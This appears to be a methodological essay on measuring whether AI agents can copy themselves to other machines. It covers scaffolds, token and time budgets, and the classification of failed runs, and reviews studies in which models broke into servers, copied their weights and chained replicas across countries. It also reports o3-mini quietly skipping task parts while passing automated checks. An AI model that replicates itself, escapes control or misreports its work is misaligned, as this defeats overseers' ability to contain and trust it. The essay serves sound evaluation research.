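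Success rates can also change from one generation of copies to the next. Centrum.cz reports that when the 9-billion-parameter model in the Anthropic study passed notes between generations, its success rate at setting up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Evaluators normally wipe an agent's memory between runs to keep the runs independent. Doing that here would have produced the 45% figure, even though a real replicator could keep its notes. A full run that stops at the first copy would also miss this improvement, so it should continue for at least another generation with the notes intact.

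## Building the agent and giving it tools

An agent can pass notes to its copies only if the scaffold saves the notes. Scaffold builders make dozens of small decisions like whether to save notes, and much of the argument over published replication results is about whether the evaluators made these decisions badly.

### What happens in each cycle

A scaffold repeats the same few operations until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out:

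1. It puts together the text that the model will read: the task, a description of the tools, and as much of the earlier work as fits.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run on a server.
3. The scaffold finds the action in that text and carries it out.
4. It adds the result to the record, often in shortened form.

The tools determine how much the model can do in a single action. Pan and colleagues gave their agents one tool for running commands and another for reading messages from a background program. The second is useful for replication because a model server has to keep running while the agent does other things.

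The model must also write its actions in the format that the scaffold expects. In early 2025 OpenAI asked o3-mini, one of its reasoning models, to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI engineers, and the model scored 0%. OpenAI suspected poor instruction following and confusion about the tool format, according to its *o3 mini system card*. The model kept calling a command-line tool that didn't exist instead of the Python tool it had, despite repeated examples and corrections. The 0% is nearly worthless as a measure of programming ability, since o3-mini solved 61% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, when it had tools that suited it.

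Planning prompts tell the model how to think before it acts. Pan and colleagues' scaffold required the model to explain the current situation, list what was still missing, note what it had learned and plan three steps ahead before it chose an action. They thought this might help with long tasks, but they didn't run the same models without these steps, so their results don't show how much they helped.

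Context management is how a scaffold handles a record of past exchanges that is too long for the model to read at once. The same scaffold dropped the oldest exchanges when space ran out. Google's Gemma 2 models could read about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1, so a Gemma agent would have lost an early password or file path much sooner. If such a model fails a long task, lack of space is a plausible reason.

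Some scaffolds also have the model propose several actions at each step and then pick one. This helps when the right action is often among the model's proposals but isn't reliably the first.

### METR's 2024 measurement

In early 2024 METR tried to measure how much this work improves an agent's performance. Its 195 tasks included repairing faulty servers, building small web services and answering difficult science questions. They were not replication tasks, though in a few the agent had to keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down.

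METR ran versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in scaffolds of increasing complexity. The simplest scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. The most complex added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. METR trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions to choose among the eight.

In the simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5±2% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30±6%. METR's work on the scaffold raised that to 38±6%. OpenAI's further training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the elaborate scaffold.

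The last gain, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant despite considerable effort. METR took this as tentative evidence that an agent is hard to improve much further once the developer has trained the model competently for this kind of work.

That is a reasonable reading, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a sizeable gain. If the two scores are independent, the gain could be anything from about zero to 16 percentage points. METR used the same tasks for both, so the true range is probably somewhat narrower. An evaluator who wants to trust a negative result has to allow for a gain at the top of that range.

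METR tried two public agents, AutoGPT and LangChain's version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold running the same GPT-4 model. The LangChain agent had performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that hung. An evaluator who tries only one well-known scaffold could easily mistake its faults for the model's limits.

METR gave several reasons its figures might be off. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, so it may have overstated the value of OpenAI's training. It had also chosen some groups of tasks because a similar agent could already do a few of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents.

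METR expected, however, that the agent could still be improved substantially. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface, and it never trained the agent on human demonstrations. OpenAI had probably also put more work into the models' performance on ordinary tasks than on dangerous ones, so there may have been more room for easy improvement on replication.

### Larger effects on coding tests

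The GPT-4 results are old, and later figures show that a scaffold can matter more than METR found. OpenAI ran o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds. In Agentless, which asks the model for candidate fixes without letting it work freely as an agent, o3-mini scored 39%. With OpenAI's internal tools for editing files and debugging, it scored 61%. The two runs used slightly different versions of the model, so the scaffold may not account for the whole 22-point difference.

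The older model o1 scored 48% in Agentless. Someone who compared the two models only in Agentless would conclude that o3-mini was worse at software work. With the internal tools, o3-mini looks better than o1, but OpenAI gave no figure for o1 with those tools, so the reader can't tell which model is ahead.

The o3-mini result is evidence that an evaluator needs to try more than one scaffold, including one designed for the model under test. But 22 points would be a poor standard correction, because the UK AI Security Institute found that the advantage of the best outside scaffolds had narrowed after late 2024, and because replication involves slow file transfers and server work that a coding test mostly leaves out.

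### The developers' negative results

The large developers' early replication tests found little capability. In *Gemini* (2023), Google reported that agents built on its Pro and Ultra models were not close to succeeding at most tasks that tested resource acquisition and self-improvement.

A 2024 Google DeepMind study also tested the first Gemini models. According to Pan and colleagues, one task was to install the open model Mistral 7B on a rented cloud machine and get it to answer a question. Another was to adapt a web-browsing agent to run on a local model. The study described agents that got stuck in loops and made things up.

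OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on autonomous replication and adaptation tasks across 100 trials. The tasks included loading an open model through a cloud account and building a password-protected relay for OpenAI's service. GPT-4o completed some of the substeps.

The o3-mini results were less clear-cut. The model sometimes passed the automatic check on two of the full tasks, but when OpenAI staff read the logs, they found that it had left out major parts of the tasks without saying so. In several runs it had installed an easier model than Mistral 7B. OpenAI was right not to count these as passes. But an agent that gets the wrong model running is noticeably more capable than one that can't set up inference at all, and recording both results only as "fail" hides that difference.

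OpenAI ran these tasks in a simple scaffold that extracted Python calls from the model's text. It had written the scaffold for o1, and o3-mini had trouble with tool formats on the code-change test, so the scaffold could have lowered o3-mini's replication scores too. But OpenAI reported no such trouble here, and o3-mini had the highest success rate of any model on several subtasks, so it can't have been getting the format wrong every time.

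The next month, OpenAI's *deep research system card* reported results from the same scaffold. Deep research, a system for long research tasks on the web, did significantly better on the subtasks than o1 and o3-mini. The improvement most likely came from the model. OpenAI had adjusted settings and tools by hand to raise one version's score on SWE-bench Verified, but it described no similar effort for the replication tasks.

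OpenAI said, as it usually does, that the scores were probably lower bounds, so they are hard to use as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Google's later summary, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the company's critical levels in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and deceptive alignment. Replication was not a separate area, so the summary doesn't provide a negative result for it.

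### The Fudan experiments

Results from Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai point the other way. The researchers ran all 32 open models in the same scaffold, told each to replicate itself, and found that 11 did so at least once in ten trials. (Some passages of the paper give the number as nine, probably from an earlier draft.) Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30%.

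They blamed the earlier negatives on poor elicitation, but the tasks also differed:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of test | Separate tasks and subtasks | Separate tasks | The full copying process in one run |
| Model to install | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | The agent's own model |
| Where it goes | A container the agent sets up | A rented cloud machine | A container on the same physical server |
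| Scaffold | Simple, few details published | Few details published | Published in full |

(A container is a sealed-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer.)

The Fudan task was harder in some ways, because the agent had to complete the process in one run and copy its scaffold as well as its weights. But it was easier in another way, because the agent was running on a working example of what it had to build. It could search its own folders and find the weights, the start-up program and a script for launching that model. GPT-4o and o3-mini had no template for the systems they had to build.

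It is difficult to blame the earlier failures on scaffolds because Pan and colleagues didn't test the closed models, give their own models OpenAI's tasks, or compare their scaffold with a plainer one. Two small experiments would have helped a lot: running Qwen2.5-32B in a bare scaffold on the Fudan task, and running it in the Fudan scaffold on OpenAI's Mistral task.

Their best indirect argument is that the successful models ranked below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on public leaderboards. If a weaker model can do the task, a stronger one presumably can too. This is fairly persuasive for o1 but less so for Gemini 1.0, which came out about six months before the earliest models that Pan and colleagues identify as possibly having the ability. The argument suggests that both closed models could have done the Fudan task, but it doesn't explain why they failed the tasks they were given.

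The results also show that a scaffold isn't enough if the model is too weak. All 32 systems used the same scaffold, and 21 never succeeded. The success rate rose with the model's average score on LiveBench, a general benchmark (correlation about 0.69), and no model that averaged below 39 succeeded.

Still, the Fudan result shows that open models released in the second half of 2024 could copy themselves to another machine, at least when the machine was already available. Earlier negative results, such as GPT-4o's 0%, therefore don't show that models of that generation couldn't do this at all. OpenAI's tasks included steps that an agent with a machine already available doesn't need, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

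### Was it just an easy local copy?

One objection is that Pan and colleagues tested something close to copying a folder and running a script. The prompt contained the address of the sign-in service and the login details, and the service then provided a container with a suitable GPU and basic software. The agent did not have to earn money or pass an identity check, although autonomous replication and adaptation in METR's original sense requires the ability to do both.

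The agents had to do more than copy files, because the researchers left some required packages off the installation list and gave no instructions for starting the replica. One successful run by Qwen2.5-72B took 32 steps. But these tasks are routine for anyone who manages servers, and the models had presumably seen plenty about them in training.

Pan and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They consider getting resources a separate ability, and they note that people may well give an agent access to a second machine for everyday work. They also made the target harder to use by removing essential software, occupying the network ports or leaving too little disk space. Qwen2.5-72B overcame each obstacle, and when disk space was short it deleted files on the target. But these demonstrations used a single model and don't establish a success rate.

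The fairest conclusion is that these models could copy themselves when given a machine. That matters for a thief willing to rent one, but it is weak evidence about an agent that has to find its own. The 21 failures are also more informative because the task was easy.

### The Palisade study

Air and colleagues tested every closed model in the same custom scaffold, which had a single tool for running commands. The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later. Because the scaffold was the same, this rise is good evidence that the models improved, though the newer ones may also suit that scaffold better.

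The older models usually broke into the target but failed at the slower work afterwards. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only eight. GPT-5.1 gained control in 77 of 85 runs, copied the weights in 22 and started a model server in one. These later failures could reflect a real limit of the models, or they could come partly from having only one command tool to manage the transfer of a file of about 119 gigabytes. A tool for following background jobs might have helped. The published rates aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

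Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs, which Air and colleagues describe as matching GPT-5.4. But the two models had different tasks and set-ups. GPT-5.4 worked as a single agent and had to install the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen3.6-27B had to copy its own smaller set of weights, and it used a different scaffold in which a second agent did the copying. It would be safer to say that two combinations of model and set-up had the same success rate.

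In one of the study's demonstrations, the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt. Each new copy attacked the next target, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Palisade also published a simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers call this an upper limit. The simulation has an unlimited supply of targets, while a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough GPUs.

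### Why the larger Qwen did worse

Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its runs against the first target, compared with 33% for Qwen3.6-27B. Its rate fell to 9% and 6% when its copies attacked later targets. A larger model doing worse than a smaller one is unusual enough to make an evaluator suspect the set-up.

The set-ups did differ. The 122-billion-parameter model ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, on two GPUs. The smaller models ran in Qwen Code CLI, which comes from the makers of the Qwen models, on one. In both scaffolds the first agent broke in and then had to launch a second agent to do the copying. Air and colleagues divided the work so that the first agent wouldn't fill its context before it finished. The counts for the first target show where the runs ended:

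| Number of runs | Qwen3.5-122B (Codex CLI) | Qwen3.6-35B (Qwen Code CLI) | Qwen3.6-27B (Qwen Code CLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 47 | 31 | 48 |
| Gained full control of the target | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| Launched the second agent | 15 | 10 | 27 |
| Produced a working replica | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The 122B and 27B models got control at similar rates (64% and 58%) and, once a second agent was running, produced a replica at similar rates (60% and 59%). Nearly all of the difference in their overall success comes from the hand-off, which the 27B model completed in 27 of 28 cases and the 122B model in only 15 of 30. If the 122B model had handed off as reliably and its later success rate had stayed the same, it would have succeeded in about 37% of runs.

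The numbers are small, and the overall difference between 19% and 33% could be chance, but the difference at the hand-off is too large to be chance.

Qwen3.6-35B used Qwen Code CLI, the same scaffold as the 27B model, but launched the second agent in only 10 of 25 cases. That scaffold therefore doesn't make the hand-off easy for every model, and Codex CLI may not explain the difference. The 27B model may instead be better at following a long instruction to the end. It is from a newer generation than the 122B model, and it appears to use more parameters for each token than either of the other two. The 122B model is labelled "A10B", meaning that it uses about 10 billion parameters per token, and the 35B model uses about 3 billion. The 27B model has no such label and appears to use all of its parameters.

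Air and colleagues write that failures after the second agent started were typically due to full context windows or transfers that timed out, not to limits of the model. This can't explain the 15 runs in which the 122B model gained control and never launched a second agent. Full context windows and timed-out transfers may also partly reflect the model's limits, because a more capable model might use less context or check on a slow transfer before it timed out.

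Both the model and the set-up are probably responsible. The 122B model seems to have been unreliable at a step that exists only because the researchers divided the work between two agents. A replicating model does not need to launch a helper in exactly that way, so 19% probably understates what the model could do with a better set-up. Air and colleagues also did not tune the scaffolds or prompts for any of the open models, and they acknowledge that tuning them could plausibly raise the rates.

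Another team could test this directly with little effort by running the 122B model in Qwen Code CLI, and then in Codex CLI with a person or a short script launching the second agent whenever the model failed to. If the rate rose only in Qwen Code CLI, the original scaffold was the problem. If it rose only with the assisted launch, the model had trouble with the hand-off, and the 19% should not count as a measure of how well it can copy itself. The code and prompts are public, so the other team wouldn't need Palisade's help.

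## Setting time and token budgets for a process that takes days

Some of the open models in the Palisade study failed because a file transfer timed out. If a test stops its runs before a capable agent could have finished, the failures reveal little about the model. Replication runs can easily end too early because several steps are slow no matter who does them.

### How long replication takes

The time needed to move the weights is the easiest to estimate. The 119-gigabyte file in the Palisade study takes 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and 2 hours 40 minutes at 100 megabits per second. GLM-5.2 is more than a terabyte and would take over 22 hours at the slower speed. A more capable agent might shorten the transfer by compressing the weights or finding a better route, but it can't increase the speed of the connection it has.

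Setting up and repairing the copy can take much longer. METR's 2024 protocol sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Fixing a problem on a Linux server takes 15 minutes to an hour. Finding a vulnerability in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet takes 64 to 256 hours. A lasting replica needs something close to inference that keeps working when hardware fails, and in late 2025 METR estimated that an expert would need more than 20 hours to set that up. These are times for people. Agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

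But an agent can't hurry other people. A cloud provider might take a day to approve a request for GPUs, and a client might take a week to pay for work. Persisting has no natural end, so the evaluator has to choose a duration, like the 48 hours in the Model X claim.

Replication could take anywhere from a few hours to several weeks, depending on what the threshold includes. Guan and colleagues gave their worm seven days per run, but most agent tests are much shorter. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, allows at most eight hours, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

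### Time, tokens, attempts and access

An evaluator caps elapsed time, tokens and the number of attempts, and usually has access to the model for a limited number of days. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for having too little of another.

Waiting should use few tokens, but that depends on the scaffold. Suppose a run's record is 100,000 tokens long and the agent checks on a transfer once a minute. If the evaluator counts everything the model reads at each step, 2 hours 40 minutes of checking uses 16 million tokens. A tool that lets the agent sleep until the transfer finishes would avoid nearly all of this. METR's protocol recommends calculating the cost of a run as if the computer reused its earlier work on text the model has already read, which makes the checks far cheaper. A cap on raw tokens would still end the run once the run reached it.

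A token cap that is too low can make a capable agent look almost useless. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent that had to build simulations passed 1 of 48 runs with a cap of 115,000 output tokens and 32 of 62 with twice that. At the lower cap, it ran out of tokens before writing anything.

More attempts help an evaluator rule out bad luck, but twenty runs of two hours each can't complete a transfer that takes three hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with splitting them across several shorter ones. Splitting helped least on tasks where the agent's changes to its environment persist, as they do on a server.

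METR's protocol also has a rule for the number of attempts. If a safety case requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, the evaluator repeats the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or else treats the model as above it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a tool that avoids unnecessary repeats by stopping once the estimate is precise enough. In testing, it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs. An evaluator could use the time and tokens saved for longer runs.

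Access time is often the hardest limit to change because the developer sets it. One of METR's standard evaluations involves about 1,000 runs and should take a day, but it typically takes one to two weeks because equipment breaks and tasks need repairs. If an evaluator has two weeks of access and a replication run lasts seven days, they can start many runs at once but can repair the scaffold and try again only once. METR's access to OpenAI's o1 was short enough for this to matter.

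### How large the budget should be

Under METR's protocol, the compute budget for a task should be at least twice the cost of the human labour needed to complete it. That is a large budget for long tasks. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, an agent has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour costs $2,000, so the compute budget should be at least $4,000 per attempt.

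AISI gives agents up to 100 million tokens on this network. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on work with the security company Irregular, says that runs of shorter cyber tasks with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even at $60 per 50 million tokens, $4,000 would buy more than 3 billion. Prices vary a lot between models, but AISI's budget, one of the largest in published testing, still seems to fall well short of METR's rule.

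A budget based on wages makes some sense for misuse, since a thief gains less from stealing an agent that costs more to use than a human expert. It makes less sense for a model acting alone, which may be running on computing time it hasn't paid for. AISI points out that abilities that were once too expensive to use become accessible as the cost per token falls, so a claim that covers the next six months should allow for cheaper tokens.

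Another way to set the budget is to work from the length of the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, compares the human time for 289 software and cyber tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each one. The tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Scaling up from that figure, a 128-hour task such as building the botnet would need at least 110 to 190 million. AISI's own rule of thumb is higher, at billions of tokens for week-long work. Both figures are above the largest budget AISI has used on its networks, though tasks vary widely around the trend.

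Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for many runs to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for routine testing, but an evaluator can't use this method if every run has failed, because there are no successes to divide by.

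### Checking whether the curve has flattened

These rules don't measure whether the agent would have done better with more time or tokens. To check, the evaluator plots the success rate against the budget and looks at whether the curve has flattened before the limit. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

In 2024, METR measured how the success rates of its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents changed with token budget. It gave them 500,000 tokens per task, which was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use, and their success rates had levelled off by then. METR could estimate success at every smaller budget from the same runs because it hadn't told the agents their limit. An agent that knows its limit may pace itself, and then the first half of a long run doesn't show how it would perform with half the budget.

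McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, define flattening precisely. If *y*(*B*) is the score in percentage points at the largest budget *B*, the rate of growth at the end is

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain that a tenfold larger budget would bring if the score kept rising at the same rate. They count the curve as flat if *g* is below 1, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

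Results since 2024 are mixed:

| Test | Largest budget per run | Still rising at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2024 agents, fairly easy tasks | 500,000 tokens | No |
| METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, software tasks | 32 million | Modest gains beyond 5 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 30 million | For some models, but by very little |
| AISI's shorter cyber tasks | 50 million | Yes, for all ten models |
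| The Last Ones | 100 million | Yes, for three of five models |

A token budget that is ample for one kind of task may be too small for replication. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points on average, but on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. Replication seems closer to the cyber work, because the agent takes many steps on unfamiliar machines and can usually check whether each one worked. AISI finds that extra computation helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes.

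The curves for The Last Ones also changed between versions of the same model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that this Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

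In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, only that newer version of Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in the comparison, had curves that flattened on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview levelled off with most of the steps done, while Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early on. With five runs scored on 32 steps, one more step in one run adds about 0.6 points, so a curve counts as flat only if no run made any more progress in the second half of its budget. Sonnet 4.5's flat curve is therefore fairly good evidence that another 100 million tokens wouldn't have helped it much in the same scaffold.

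A flat curve can still mislead. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a timeout or a cap on the number of turns can produce one, because the agent never gets to use the extra tokens. A worse problem for replication is that a success rate that stays at zero is also flat. Suppose an evaluator had capped runs on The Last Ones at 20 million tokens and plotted only complete attacks. The rate would have been zero at both 10 million and 20 million, so *g* would have been zero and the evaluator would have concluded that more tokens would not help. But the first complete attacks needed at least 30 million. The check is useful only if the score records partial progress.

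### When the tasks are too short

Evaluators can avoid very long replication runs by using a more general measure, the model's time horizon. This is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that the model completes at a given success rate. If replication takes an expert 100 hours and a model's 50% horizon is two hours, that is decent indirect evidence that the model can't replicate. Horizons depend on scoring choices, such as how to treat runs in which the model cheated, but these choices wouldn't change the horizon enough to close such a large gap.

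The argument no longer works for the strongest models. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Very few of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 take at least eight hours, and a March analysis by METR (2026) adds that none takes more than 30 hours. Among the 96 longer-format tasks that people have been timed completing, three quarters take less than 1.3 hours, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), from October, still applies the 16-hour limit, leaving out models with longer horizons when it fits a trend.

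A horizon of 16 hours or more can't show that a model would fail at work lasting several days. METR would need longer tasks to test that, and paying experts to spend a week on each one is expensive.

AISI has a similar problem with its shorter cyber tasks. In May, the longest took 12 hours and only six took eight or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits these runs to 2.5 million tokens, partly because without the cap models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The cap is reasonable for comparing models over the years, but it's a bad basis for concluding that a model can't do something. When AISI raised it to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the leading models went from about 2 hours to 14. The second figure is longer than any task in the May suite, so it relies on extrapolation. Someone using these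 horizons to judge whether a model could manage a ten-hour replication task would reach opposite conclusions under the two budgets.

### Why agents leave budgets unused

An agent won't necessarily use the extra time it is given. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for its own tokens and separate credits for GPUs. It could check what remained at any time. According to R&D World, one agent spent $1,130 on tokens and the other $1,235, each about 40% of the budget. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results.

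The agents settled on an approach far too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. One declared the project finished seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its scaffold's AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

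A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. The agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Reporting only the six-day limit would mislead readers about how long the agent worked.

Agents also stop early outside open-ended research. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on long AI development tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 70 and 66 minutes per task, apparently because they often stopped before their time was up. For GPT-5.5's results on PostTrainBench, a test of training small models, the benchmark's team manually prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

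However, unspent budget doesn't prove under-elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively think that more time or money would not have changed their results much, though more reasoning within each step might have. It is also easier for an agent to tell when a replication is finished than when a research paper is, because it can test whether the copy responds. An agent is therefore probably less likely to wrongly conclude that it has succeeded at replication than that it has written a good paper, though it may still decide too soon that replication is impossible.

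Some ways to keep an agent working are much more effective than others. Experiments from June 2026 had agents learn a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of ratings. When agents were allowed more ratings, they used a smaller share of them. Most agents that were told to work harder eventually insisted that they had run out of ideas, with more than half of their ratings left on average. Agents that had to use 95% of their ratings before finishing used them up on prompts they had already tried. Replacing the agent with a fresh one that had its predecessor's notes worked much better, and so did telling the agent that the task was achievable. Together, these two changes roughly doubled the score.

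Whether an evaluator should push this hard depends on whether the claim covers a stolen model or a model acting alone. A thief can restart an agent that gives up, so the evaluator should too. A model acting alone might give up in the real world as it did in the test, but an evaluator who counts on this is relying on a habit that the next round of training could remove. In either case, the evaluator should log how much time and how many tokens each failed run used, and whether it ended because it reached a limit or because the agent stopped.

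### A run that ends too early

Here is an invented example. An agent needs about an hour to rent a machine and nearly three to move its weights there. Repairing the installation takes until about hour 5, when the agent usually begins the last step, starting the copy. The evaluator lets 20 runs continue for eight hours, without telling the agent the limit, and notes how many have reached each milestone at three points:

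| Time since the start | Rented a machine | Moved the weights | Model answering | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 18 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 |

The agent succeeds in 60% of runs when it has eight hours, but scores 0 out of 20 when it has two. A careful evaluator who doubled the two-hour limit to check might get 0 out of 20 again and wrongly conclude that time wasn't the problem.

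The obvious remedy is to let the runs go on longer. An evaluator who can't afford that, or whose access is about to end, has other options, but they all leave some doubt.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the whole set-up, including the machines and the agent's record. The evaluator could save one at hour 4 and start twenty new runs from it, repeating the last steps without redoing the first four hours. But only runs that have gone well reach hour 4 in good condition, so the success rate from there overstates the agent's chances from the beginning. If no run gets that far and a person prepares the starting point instead, the exercise becomes a component test.

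The evaluator could instead stop each run at the limit and resume it the next day. This preserves the agent's own mistakes, but logins expire and a rented machine may no longer be available. The agent may also lose some of its accumulated context, as happened each time a software fault forced Kirgis and colleagues to reset one of their two agents. They reset one 14 times and the other five times. They saw no difference in the quality of the papers, which is mildly reassuring about resumed runs, but two projects are too few to settle the question.

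Partial credit would have exposed the problem in the table, because 15 runs moved the weights between hours 2 and 4 while the count of working copies stayed at zero. But partial credit can mislead because milestones aren't equally hard. In the Palisade study, Claude Opus 4 always took control of the target but rarely produced a working replica. The agent can also get stuck before reaching the part the evaluator wants to measure. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a test of attacks on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI couldn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

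Evaluators can extrapolate the curve beyond the largest budget they can afford. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so the model should reach about 35% at 100 million and 50% at about 650 million. The straight line can't continue forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and an agent might get stuck long before that. AISI is still developing methods to forecast large-budget runs from small-budget ones. These methods will be hardest to apply when every run has scored zero, because there is no slope to extend. The evaluator then has to extrapolate from milestones or pay for the longer run.

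## Sorting failed runs into refusals, bugs and real limits

A longer run doesn't help an agent that refused the task in its first message or one whose test server crashed. Someone has to read the log and work out why a run failed before it can count as evidence of inability. METR's elicitation guidelines include a procedure for this.

### METR's procedure

METR sorts failures by how hard they would be to fix:

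| Kind of failure | What it means | Example | What happens on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix on nearly any task, and unrelated to underlying ability | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | The evaluator repairs it |
| Real | No obvious fix, and no way to tell whether the model could easily learn the skill | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | It stands |
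| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on this task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | It depends on what the evaluator decided beforehand |

The evaluator needs a development set of tasks for practice and a test set for the score. On the development set, the evaluator looks for the most important causes of failure, fixes the spurious ones and tries to remove the others with training or a better scaffold. This work can stop when no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has addressed every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, it can also stop after the evaluator has addressed the five biggest causes.

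The evaluator then runs the test set and reads every run that fell short of full marks. For a spurious failure, METR lets the evaluator fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the mistake by hand and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. The evaluator can do the same for any other type of failure they decided to patch while working on the development set. All other failures are left as they are, even if the evaluator can now see how to fix them. Otherwise the evaluator could keep adjusting the agent until it passed those tasks, and the score would no longer indicate how it does on others.

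Failures caused by bugs in the agent, the task or the computers always count as spurious. METR counts a failure that comes from the model's habits as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct the mistake, an evaluator could train GPT-4 to spot it reliably, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how many tokens a file transfer will use, a line in the prompt may correct it, so the failure is spurious. If it guesses too low on some runs and too high on others, METR would call the failure real.

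These categories were also informed guesses, because METR had not confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to fixes as expected. It applied them when it tested GPT-4o in 2024 on 77 tasks, all easier than replication. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classed 78 of the mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. About half of the failures were therefore poor evidence of what GPT-4o couldn't do.

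METR also tested whether correcting a seemingly spurious mistake would make a failed run succeed. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, rewound each to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent repeated almost the same action until it ran out of tokens.

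Counting spurious failures as successes would have credited GPT-4o with ten successes instead of four. Ten runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the gap suggests that this method is too generous. Fixing the cause and rerunning the task takes more work, but it shows whether the agent can also get past the next obstacle.

### Warning signs

Some problems are easier to see in the scores than in any single log. Low scores on easy tasks may mean the elicitation is poor. If an agent often fails to unpack a file or start a program, its failure to replicate is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

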